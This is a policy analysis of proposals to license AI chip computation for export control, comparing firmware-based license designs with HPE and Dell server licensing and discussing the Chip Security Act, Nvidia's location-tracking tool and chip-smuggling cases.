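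Choosing what to meter is harder. Kulp and colleagues listed several things a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy and clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor's work). Each captures a different kind of use. A meter on the links between chips, for example, would register large jobs spread over many chips but hardly affect someone working on one. A meter on floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractions, would miss work the owner had converted to whole numbers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting more than one thing, partly to make tampering harder.

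### A design for chips already sold

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest license design that might work. It needs no new hardware, so a chipmaker could in principle deliver it to existing chips as a firmware update. The license contains the number of clock cycles allowed, the identity of one chip and a license number. The sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over six days on a chip running at an assumed 1.8 billion cycles a second.

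When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and then looks in its memory for a license. It checks that the license names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible number, that the regulator's signature is genuine, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before. If it finds no valid license, it reports an error and won't compute. Otherwise it records the license number, so that nobody can reuse the license, and starts counting down the allowance.

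Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time in use. An iLO controller takes the date from sources that the customer controls, which is a weakness for licenses that expire on a set date. Cycle counts avoid this weakness because setting a clock back wouldn't restore cycles that an AI chip had already counted.

The design depends on three hardware features. The first is firmware verification. The chipmaker signs the firmware, which contains the public key for checking the regulator's licenses, so the chipmaker and the regulator must each keep a private key safe. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge a license. That doesn't help if someone steals the chipmaker's key and signs firmware that ignores licenses.

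Rollback protection is especially important for chips already in use, because each of them has run genuine, signed firmware from before licensing existed. But it has no effect until the owner installs the new firmware and sets the chip to refuse older versions. Petrie proposes making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future exports. These are good incentives for a large cloud company, but a smuggler who already has the chips probably doesn't expect to get either benefit.

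The third feature is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner can't rewrite. It holds the chip's identity and the number of the last license used. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents, use a license, restore the copy and use the same license again. Petrie prefers to record licenses in spare fuses, tiny elements that the chip can change permanently but only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip without suitable memory could instead create a request containing a random number each time it starts, and wait for the regulator to sign that request. A saved reply wouldn't match the new number, but the owner would have to reach the regulator after every restart.

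Nvidia's product brief for its H100 chip describes firmware verification, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. Petrie infers that the chip must also have secure memory, since rollback protection has to store the oldest permitted version somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that this memory has room for license numbers. A list of security features is also limited evidence of security, since Supermicro listed similar features for boards on which Binarly later ran altered firmware.

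Petrie estimates that a chipmaker could develop a proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. The programming is probably simpler than it was for Nvidia's mining limit, because the chip doesn't have to recognize a particular use. But the mining limit first failed because Nvidia released a driver without it, and licensing firmware could fail the same way. Petrie warns that one flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on any chip that hadn't yet installed a later version.

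The design also does not rule out physical attacks. Someone with the right equipment might alter the wiring to the meter or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie responds that such attacks may be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. That is plausible for attacks that require delicate work on each chip, but not for a software flaw found on one chip and used on all of them.

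### Ten thousand chips for thirty days

Suppose a regulator wants to let a company use 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, roughly the H100's peak for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40 percent of the peak. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so each chip performs:

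989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^21 operations

All 10,000 chips together perform about 1.0 × 10^25 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" on AI training, gives 10^25 operations as an example of a threshold that would trigger closer scrutiny.

The regulator could issue 10,000 licenses, each allowing one named chip to perform 1.0 × 10^21 operations. This is the most direct way to express the allowance, but the chip has to count every operation reliably. An ordinary 64-bit counter goes up to about 1.8 × 10^19, so it would overflow after about 13 hours of this work unless the chip counted in larger units, such as millions of operations.

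In Petrie's format, 30 days at 1.8 billion cycles a second comes to about 4.7 × 10^15 cycles, which fits easily in the counter. Cycles pass at the same rate whether the chip is calculating or waiting, so they are a poor unit for capping the size of a training run, though a good one for deciding who may use a chip. If the company improved its software and went from 40 to 60 percent of the peak, the same license would allow 1.5 × 10^21 operations, and the theoretical maximum is about 2.6 × 10^21. A regulator who wanted to be certain that no chip exceeded 1.0 × 10^21 could allow only 12 days' worth of cycles. A company still running at 40 percent would then have to stop after less than half of the work the regulator meant to permit.

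Neither kind of license limits the total amount of computation. The company could reach 10^25 operations in 15 days with 20,000 licensed chips, or in 60 days with 5,000. The regulator would have to add up the licenses it issues to each owner, and an owner could hide the total by splitting the licenses among several companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that a developer could also split one large training run into smaller jobs that each stay under a cap. The license also can't show whether 10,000 chips trained one model or served thousands of unrelated customers.

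Restarts are a more ordinary problem, because in Petrie's basic design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. A chip with a 30-day license that restarted on day 10 would lose 20 days. The regulator could instead issue thirty one-day licenses for each chip, so that a restart would lose at most a day, but it would then have to sign 300,000 licenses a month for this one company. If each license used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out in a little over three months on daily licenses. With monthly licenses the fuses could last eight years, though a chip that restarted every week would use them up in less than two.

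Licenses that run out at different times would also be a problem, because chips working on the same training run usually have to exchange results constantly, and one that stops can hold up the others. Petrie suggests letting a chip store several licenses to prevent interruptions, but this makes it easier for an owner to stockpile them before a regulator cuts off the supply. To limit this, the regulator could issue more licenses only after a chip sends a signed report that it has used its earlier ones.

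### What the researchers cite as a precedent

These papers make little use of commercial feature licensing, and when they cite it, their example is Intel On Demand. O'Gara and colleagues cite On Demand as a licensing system already deployed commercially, and in the same passage they describe research on licensing AI hardware as "nascent". They claim only that such products exist, which was true of Intel's product.

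Al Ramiah and colleagues go a little further and call Intel's On Demand a "real-world precedent", because customers could activate processor features remotely through firmware. On Demand supports the claim that a chip can check a license and change what it does. A pause button also requires the chip to stop when its license runs out, and nothing in Intel's published design did that. The paper rates offline licensing in firmware as easy to implement but low in resistance to tampering, so it doesn't treat Intel's product as proof that the check would withstand an attack. It appeared in September 2025, two months before Intel archived its public On Demand documents.

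The RAND comparison described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the stronger claim that On Demand was commercially viable. Intel's later withdrawal undermines that claim more than the technical ones.

Petrie makes only one commercial comparison, using Nvidia's mining limit to estimate roughly how much programming the design would need. Petrie doesn't mention iLO or iDRAC, and neither do the other two papers in their discussions of offline licensing. For some purposes, Dell would have been a better example than Intel because its licenses name one machine and work offline. Its rack subscription also has an expiry date, although only management functions stop when it lapses.

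### The accelerator or the management controller

A BMC might be a convenient place for the license check because it already handles licenses, runs when the rest of the server is off, and can cut the power. A server maker could add the check to the BMC's firmware without waiting for Nvidia to change a chip.

The BMC doesn't count the operations that an accelerator performs, but it could measure energy, which is on Kulp and colleagues' list. A chip that draws 700 watts continuously uses 504 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, so the BMC could allow that amount and then turn the server off. This limit would be crude because the energy needed for a given calculation depends on the chip, the type of arithmetic and the quality of the software. If the BMC measures the power consumption of the whole server, the reading also includes the fans and the ordinary processors. If it gets a separate reading from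 the accelerator, it has to rely on the accelerator's firmware.

Cutting the power is just as crude. AI servers often hold eight accelerators, so cutting a server's power over one expired license would also shut down the other seven. A power cap would be less disruptive, but it could still slow properly licensed work on the same machine.

The more serious weakness is that a smuggler could move accelerators from a licensed server to one whose BMC has no such check. The owner might not even need another server, because HPE's transfer of ownership lets customers replace iLO with firmware they sign themselves. To rely on a BMC check, a government would have to end that option on AI servers and also bind each accelerator to its original BMC. The accelerator would then need its own check to prevent it from working with an unapproved BMC.

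A check in the accelerator goes wherever the chip goes. It can use the chip's own counters and stop only that chip. But the chipmaker has to build it, and a version with stronger hardware protection takes longer than a firmware update. Petrie estimates two to four years for new chips.

The BMC could still deliver the license, as it did for Intel On Demand on Lenovo's servers. Its power readings could also provide a check on an accelerator's reported use. If an accelerator reported almost no use while drawing 700 watts for a week, an inspector would have reason to investigate. An owner who controlled the BMC could falsify the readings, so they would be better for catching careless cheating than for proving compliance.

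### Which parts of iLO and iDRAC would carry over

| Task | What HPE or Dell already does | What an AI-chip license would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the machine | Dell ties a license to a server's service tag | A permanent identity inside each accelerator |
| Deliver licenses | Dell's console can send them to 1,000 controllers at a time | A regulator that issues them, and a route to the accelerator |
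| Limit use | Trials and some subscriptions end after a set time | A meter of the chip's work |
| Prevent reuse | Dell accepts a trial once per product | A record that an owner with laboratory tools can't reset |
| Respond to expiry | Most servers lose management functions | A safe way to slow or stop computation |
| Report to the issuer | Dell's software lists each server's license tier | A signed report of the meter and firmware version |

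Dell's experience would be most useful for administering licenses. A regulator would need Dell's bulk delivery of licenses, its warnings before a subscription expires and some version of its temporary licenses for repaired machines. HPE's typed keys would be much less useful, since they probably aren't tied to one machine.

A license for AI chips would need much stronger security than iLO or iDRAC licensing, because the user may be the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale with three levels of attacker: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but hide it, and those who spend heavily and don't care who knows. Most HPE and Dell customers are at the lowest level, but a government that diverted chips for a military project could be at the highest.

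In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious design with that kind of opponent in mind. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it as an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that monitors its instructions and data transfers. The second processor could issue signed receipts for each piece of a calculation, which an inspector could add up to find how much computing went into a finished model. This would address the problem of totals, which single-chip licenses leave open. The design is also much further from use. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the hardware doesn't yet exist and would take years of research.

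### What the Chip Security Act would require

No US law required AI chips to carry such a mechanism as of December 4, 2026, but Congress was close to requiring a way to detect smuggled chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. By November, it was one of three chip measures under consideration for the annual defense bill (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach them, and the text of the defense bill could appear within days, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

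Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the bill's March version. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The bill's broad definition of the term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the approved site.

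A chip could meet this requirement and still run normally after a smuggler took it to China, as long as someone could detect the move. The mechanism wouldn't have to be in the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise ones, so an owner might have time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. The objection is sensible, but the Commerce Department could still choose to make the inspections unannounced.

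The bill also provides for "enhanced" mechanisms, which the Secretary would assess within two years of enactment. The Secretary could then choose to require them within another two years. If the bill became law in December 2026, a requirement for stronger protection might not come until the end of 2030. The May 2025 version allowed one year for the assessment and made the later requirement mandatory. It also set a 180-day deadline for the basic mechanisms.

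Another provision would require the Commerce Department to write a rule for reporting cases where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, including evidence of tampering. The rule would allow reasonable time for repairs first, which matters because a broken network card and a smuggled chip could look the same for the first few days. HPE and Dell have no comparable way to learn that a customer has altered a controller.

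### Software that checks where a chip is

Location checks have moved from designs to products faster than offline licensing has. In the most promising remote method, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers can narrow the area where the chip might be. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy, but O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a chip it can't locate as suspicious.

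The owner can attack this check much as they would attack a license. Someone who extracted the chip's private key could put it in a device at the approved site, and that device would answer the signals while the real chip ran elsewhere. Location checks and offline licenses therefore both depend on secrets that the owner can't read out of the hardware.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about a comparison of five kinds of checks. The CSET researchers concluded that only two, physical inspections and timed signals, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and Feldgoise said the signal method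 still had serious limits.

Nvidia already has software for this purpose, called Fleet Intelligence. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the free tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Cloud providers in Southeast Asia also reportedly had to join a monitoring program to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

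Nvidia's location verification tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, but the company gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They can therefore distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not an approved data center from a warehouse across town. Near a border, they may not show which country a chip is in.

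Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Chips never enrolled in Fleet Intelligence won't report from a forbidden location. The tool is more likely to help when an enrolled chip stops reporting and someone follows up.

A working product also weakens the argument that tracking can't be done. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him the company could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when asked to confirm his account.

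Petrie's design for offline licensing exists only on paper, with an estimated schedule, and no chipmaker appears to have announced an AI chip that stops working when a regulator's license expires. The component closest to use is the firmware protection that Nvidia built into chips such as the H100 for other reasons. CNAS recommended that the government fund research on the remaining components and exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. The exemption would give chipmakers a commercial reason to build those features.

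A regulator could eventually renew a chip's license only after the chip passed a location check. A chip moved to a forbidden country would then stop working once it used up its remaining allowance, even if investigators never found it. An honest company's chips would also stop if its network kept them from responding to the check.

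## Testing the argument from server licenses to AI chips

HPE and Dell have sold servers with locked functions for many years. They deliver licenses to thousands of machines, some of which never go online, and customers who dislike the charge mostly keep buying. Intel moved the license check into the processor, and IBM keeps whole processors locked until the customer pays. A license for AI computation would therefore extend an existing industry practice. The chipmaker would lock a different function, and a regulator, rather than a sales department, would sign the license.

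Supporters of AI-chip licensing rarely put the argument this strongly. CNAS comes fairly close when it lists commercial uses of similar hardware, such as the iPhone's block on unauthorized apps and the security chips that some video games use against cheating. But readers can easily infer the strong version from a statement like "servers already need licenses", and some of the strong version's premises are sound.

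### Locking the function and issuing the license

Intel and IBM have both shown that a device can withhold a function it contains. No server license stops the machine's main work when it expires, but Dell's key manager comes close by leaving the drives locked. Adding such a stop to an AI chip would take substantial engineering but no new principle, so this premise carries over from servers.

Dell already issues licenses in bulk, but each one lasts for the life of the server, and Dell mainly needs to know that the customer has paid. A regulator would have to reassess every few weeks whether an applicant still had the chips and was telling the truth about who was using them. Petrie argues that chipmakers shouldn't make this decision, partly because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. The chipmakers' existing servers could still distribute the licenses.

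An applicant could get around the lock by lying. A front company in Malaysia could apply for licenses each month and forward the files to China, where the chips would accept them without going online.

Supporters can reasonably reply that licensing turns smuggling into a continuing fraud. At present, a smuggler can stop lying after deceiving the seller and perhaps an inspector. Under licensing, the front company would have to keep lying for as long as the chips ran, and a regulator who found chips missing could refuse the next renewal. That depends on someone checking, which Dell doesn't have to do. The server precedent covers delivering licenses but not deciding who should get them.

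### What it pays to break

Someone who breaks a lock usually spends a large amount once to find the method, then a smaller amount on each machine. If finding the method costs F, altering each server costs c, and the gain per server is g, the attack is profitable when the number of servers exceeds F ÷ (g − c). If c is at least as large as g, the attack is never profitable.

Suppose that finding a method costs $1 million and using it costs nothing. Dell charged $1,193 for its top iDRAC10 bundle in May 2025, so an attacker would need to use the method on 839 servers to recover the $1 million. At the March 2026 price of $1,785, the number falls to 561.

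One price for an AI server comes from a smuggling case. According to The Daily Signal, a criminal complaint describes an attempt to order 750 servers for about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. At that price, the attacker needs only five servers. A current top model probably costs more, because the order dates from 2023 and early 2024 and 150 of the servers didn't have restricted chips. At twice the price, the attacker would need three.

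The table shows how the result changes with the cost of altering each server, assuming eight AI chips per server and the same fixed cost of $1 million.

| Cost of altering each server | Servers needed to gain from a $1,785 license | Servers needed to gain from a $227,000 AI server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 561 | 5 |
| $1,000 | 1,274 | 5 |
| $80,000 ($10,000 per chip) | Never pays | 7 |
| $200,000 ($25,000 per chip) | Never pays | 38 |
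| $240,000 ($30,000 per chip) | Never pays | Never pays |

Dell's license would be protected if breaking it took a technician a few hours per server, but the AI server would be protected only if an attack cost about $28,000 per chip. An attack through a firmware flaw would fall in the table's top row, while one that required opening the chip and rewiring it under a microscope might fall in the bottom row.

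The server's full price is the right measure of the gain for someone whose servers have already stopped, because unlocking them restores their value. Someone who hasn't bought the servers yet must also pay for them, so they gain only the markup that a forbidden buyer will pay. With a markup of $50,000 per server, an attacker whose method costs $1 million would need 21 servers to profit, which is still far below 561.

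A chipmaker could also make the unlocking method much more expensive to find. If finding it cost $100 million, the attacker would need to unlock about 440 servers at full value to recover that. But Fox News puts one alleged smuggling scheme at $2.5 billion, which would buy about 11,000 servers at the same price. Spending $100 million to unlock them would add 4 percent to the cost. Several smugglers could share one method, just as anyone with Supermicro's secret could make keys for its boards.

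CNAS suggests a defense that server vendors lack: requiring chips to install the latest firmware each time they renew their licenses. The chipmaker could then repair a flaw before many smugglers learned of it. This would help only with chips that were still locked, because once an attacker had removed the license check from a chip, it would need neither licenses nor updates.

The precedent fails on incentives. No one has publicly broken the current iLO or iDRAC license check, but this is evidence only about a lock that would save someone at most a couple of thousand dollars per server if broken. The same calculation also doesn't explain why many companies with more than 561 servers still pay for licenses.

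### Contracts, copyright and smugglers

Large customers have other reasons to pay. A bank that forged licenses would break a contract with a vendor it depends on, and any unhappy employee could report it.

US copyright law may add another risk. Section 1201, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act added in 1998, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids selling tools made for that purpose. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so someone who breaks its encryption to remove a license check could violate the law even if she owns the machine.

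The law is less clear when a lock protects a machine's function and not its code. In 2004, a federal appeals court refused to apply Section 1201 to the chip that stopped Lexmark printers from accepting other companies' cartridges. The court reasoned that anyone who owned the printer could already read its software, so the lock didn't control access to it. The same year, another appeals court ruled in a case about garage-door openers that a violation requires some connection to copyright infringement. A third court rejected that requirement in 2010. An owner who got an AI chip to compute without copying or decrypting any firmware might therefore have a defense in some courts. The law also has exceptions for security testing, and the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years.

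Section 1201 would matter most to a company with US offices and a business to protect. It would add little to a smuggler's legal risk, because breaking a digital lock for profit carries up to five years in prison for a first offense, while a criminal violation of US export controls already carries up to 20.

In recent cases, smugglers have taken that larger risk and worked to hide it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun had a Southeast Asian company order servers from a US manufacturer, supposedly for its own use, and diverted them to China. MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the department's announcement, describes dummy servers that they allegedly set up to mislead inspectors. Prosecutors also say people in the scheme used a hair dryer to alter labels.

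The manufacturer, Supermicro, put the two defendants it employed on leave and stopped working with the third, Sun, who was a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Chip-level checks would have made this deception harder. A dummy server can fool someone who counts boxes, but it can't produce a signed answer from a chip that is in another country. But the case allegedly involved people inside the manufacturer. Petrie warns that an attacker could get a chipmaker's employee to add a back door or prepare altered firmware, and if that firmware had a genuine signature, it would defeat the license check on every chip that loaded it.

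Other smugglers have worked inside the United States. In its case against a man named Gong, the U.S. Department of Justice says his workers replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs in US warehouses with labels for "SANDKYAN", a fake company. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges against four people, all US residents. Prosecutors can reach such intermediaries, but rarely the company in China that ends up with the chips. That company also has the most time and the best reason to attack the lock.

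Sellers do stop some orders. The complaint over the 750 servers says Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal investigators, and the purchase had fallen through by February 2024. The indictments prove that Nvidia's screening worked on those buyers, though in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia presents them as proof that its screening works in general. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

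Some evasion doesn't involve moving a chip. In his opening statement, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could have valid licenses. A license that lists a chip and its owner doesn't identify the owner's customers, so a regulator would still need rules for cloud companies and some way to check that they comply.

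The precedent applies partly to AI chips. A large, law-abiding cloud company would probably respect a chip license for the same reasons that a bank respects an iLO license. Those reasons don't apply to smugglers or the final buyers, and the lock exists mainly to stop these people.

### How much evasion each scheme can survive

HPE still sells iLO Advanced although people trade keys for it online. Copied keys cost HPE less in lost sales than their official price, because many hobbyists would never have paid it. If a tenth of all servers with the paid functions ran on copied keys, HPE would lose at most a tenth of its potential license revenue, and pursuing hobbyists might cost more than it recovered.

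Suppose that a million AI chips need licenses and owners defeat the lock on a tenth of them. The harm might be slight if those 100,000 chips were spread across hundreds of small companies, but if one military program had them all, the rule would have failed at its main purpose. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that only a handful of developers worked at the frontier of AI, typically using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train a system. A server vendor could write off the loss of a tenth of its licenses, but the same share of these AI chips would be roughly enough to supply another frontier developer.

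The best reply is that a lock should be compared with the controls that exist now. If smugglers really took 450,000 chips to China in two years, a lock that stopped half of them would be a large improvement, and it would make each remaining chip more expensive. This is a good argument for trying such a lock, but it depends on what smugglers would do, which HPE's sales can't help predict. A vendor can profit without knowing how many keys people copy, but a regulator has to know how many chips got past the controls and whether one owner has collected them.

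The answer also depends on the rule's goal. A rule meant to raise the price of smuggled computing can work even with many evaders, but one meant to keep every unapproved developer below a certain amount of computing may fail with only three. Server licensing fails as a precedent for the second kind of rule, which is the harder and more ambitious use of chip licensing.

### Kill switches and back doors

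Server customers complained about prices, transfers and paying twice, but the main public objection to controls in AI chips has been that they give someone else power over the machine. In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in and that no secret backdoor could be good.

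Supporters of hardware controls also oppose secret back doors. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in way for officials to read private data, as an example to avoid. It argues that well-designed mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor a back door. Offline licensing fits this description fairly well because the rule could be public, nobody would have to send the chip a command, and the owner would know in advance how much work the current license allowed.

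The "kill switch" objection is harder to dismiss. Petrie lists the ability to halt AI chips in an emergency among the design's benefits, and a regulator would do this by issuing no more licenses. The chips would stop days or weeks later instead of at once, but that delay might matter little to an owner who depended on them. Nvidia's security concern also still applies in a different form, because an attacker could stop everyone's chips by keeping the licensing service offline for long enough. Stealing the regulator's signing key would let an attacker issue licenses, but not use them to stop chips.

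A few days before Nvidia's statement, on July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips but didn't publish evidence that the H20 had any. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese authorities then reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20.

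This episode shows how a proposed control can hurt sales before anyone builds it. It is weaker evidence about what foreign customers would accept, because the Chinese government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and had reason to welcome a security scare. If a lock is meant to keep chips out of China, a Chinese refusal to buy locked chips hardly counts against it. Refusals in countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would do more damage, since American chipmakers want to keep those customers.

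Supporters can offer these customers something in return. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable checks could reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries. A buyer in such a country would then be choosing between a licensed chip and no chip, which makes the license much more attractive. A technical check could also help chipmakers enforce their own terms. Some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming processors to train AI, which the company's terms prohibit.

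US policy has moved toward selling some chips with conditions. Newsday reports that new Commerce Department rules in early 2026 let Nvidia apply to sell the H200 to approved customers in China, but not its more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. A group of Democratic senators objected that the H200 could help China's military. The rules relied on approving the customer, so the dispute was over whether that was enough protection.

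Nvidia's position has also changed. In November 2026, it announced that customers could use Fleet Intelligence, its location tool, in US government audits, and expressed confidence in Congress to set limits on exports. Bloomberg described this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The announcement came a day before Huang first appeared before lawmakers investigating smuggled chips, so it may reflect political pressure more than a change of mind.

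Nvidia has accepted a tool that reports on chips, but the announcement describes nothing that would let anyone stop a chip from working. This is consistent with what the company said in 2025. Its customers abroad have had little chance to respond, and many would struggle to find an equal supply of chips elsewhere.

Buyers' acceptance of server licenses is some evidence that they would accept licenses on AI chips. Buyers tolerate a lot when the seller has something they badly want, as IBM's customers have for decades. But customers who pay for an optional server console have never had to decide whether to accept a license that a foreign government must renew for their hardware to keep computing.

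### When the license check is wrong

When a setup program or a Hitachi conversion disabled iLO licenses, customers lost management functions and time. Vendors can tolerate such mistakes because the license lock doesn't stop the server from running its workloads.

On August 12, 2008, VMware customers with valid licenses found that they couldn't start virtual machines, although those already running carried on. VMware's software lets one physical server run many virtual machines, and its developers had forgotten to remove an expiry date from a recent update. VMware released a fix within about a day, and some customers got around the problem sooner by setting their servers' clocks back. An AI chip that timed its license by counting clock cycles would deliberately prevent that workaround.

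Training clusters would be especially sensitive to licensing errors. If one license renewal in 10,000 wrongly failed, a cluster of 10,000 chips with daily licenses would lose an average of one chip a day. Each stopped chip could hold up the whole training run until the operators replaced it or restarted from a saved copy. The same error rate among 10,000 iLO licenses, which customers enter only once, would inconvenience one administrator in total.

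A hospital has a smaller computing budget, but an interruption could do it more harm. If it rented computing from a cloud company to run an AI system that flags urgent scans, the cloud company would hold the licenses. If the company filed its paperwork late, or the regulator suspected it of helping a smuggler, the hospital could lose the system despite having done nothing wrong, and perhaps without knowing that a license existed.

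A regulator could reduce these risks by providing generous spare licenses, warning users early and slowing chips down before stopping them completely. It could also avoid licensing most users. O'Gara and colleagues recommend concentrating on the few developers at the frontier and note that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. A hospital with eight chips would not concern the regulator, but its chips may be the same model as those in a training cluster. The hospital's chips would therefore need long licenses or none, which smugglers would try to exploit by posing as hospitals.

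Some protections against cheating would also make honest errors more harmful to owners. To catch an owner who tampers with the meter, Petrie suggests comparing several readings of the chip's use. This would deter tampering only if a mismatch carried a penalty, such as canceling the rest of the license, but a faulty sensor could produce the same mismatch. Petrie also mentions hardware that destroys the chip when it detects a physical attack, and a false alarm would destroy an honest owner's chip.

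The precedent fails when it comes to the consequences of errors, because iLO and iDRAC license failures rarely stop anyone's work. A regulator would need to know how often a check wrongly stops a working AI chip, which would take long trials on real clusters with the check's ability to stop chips disabled.
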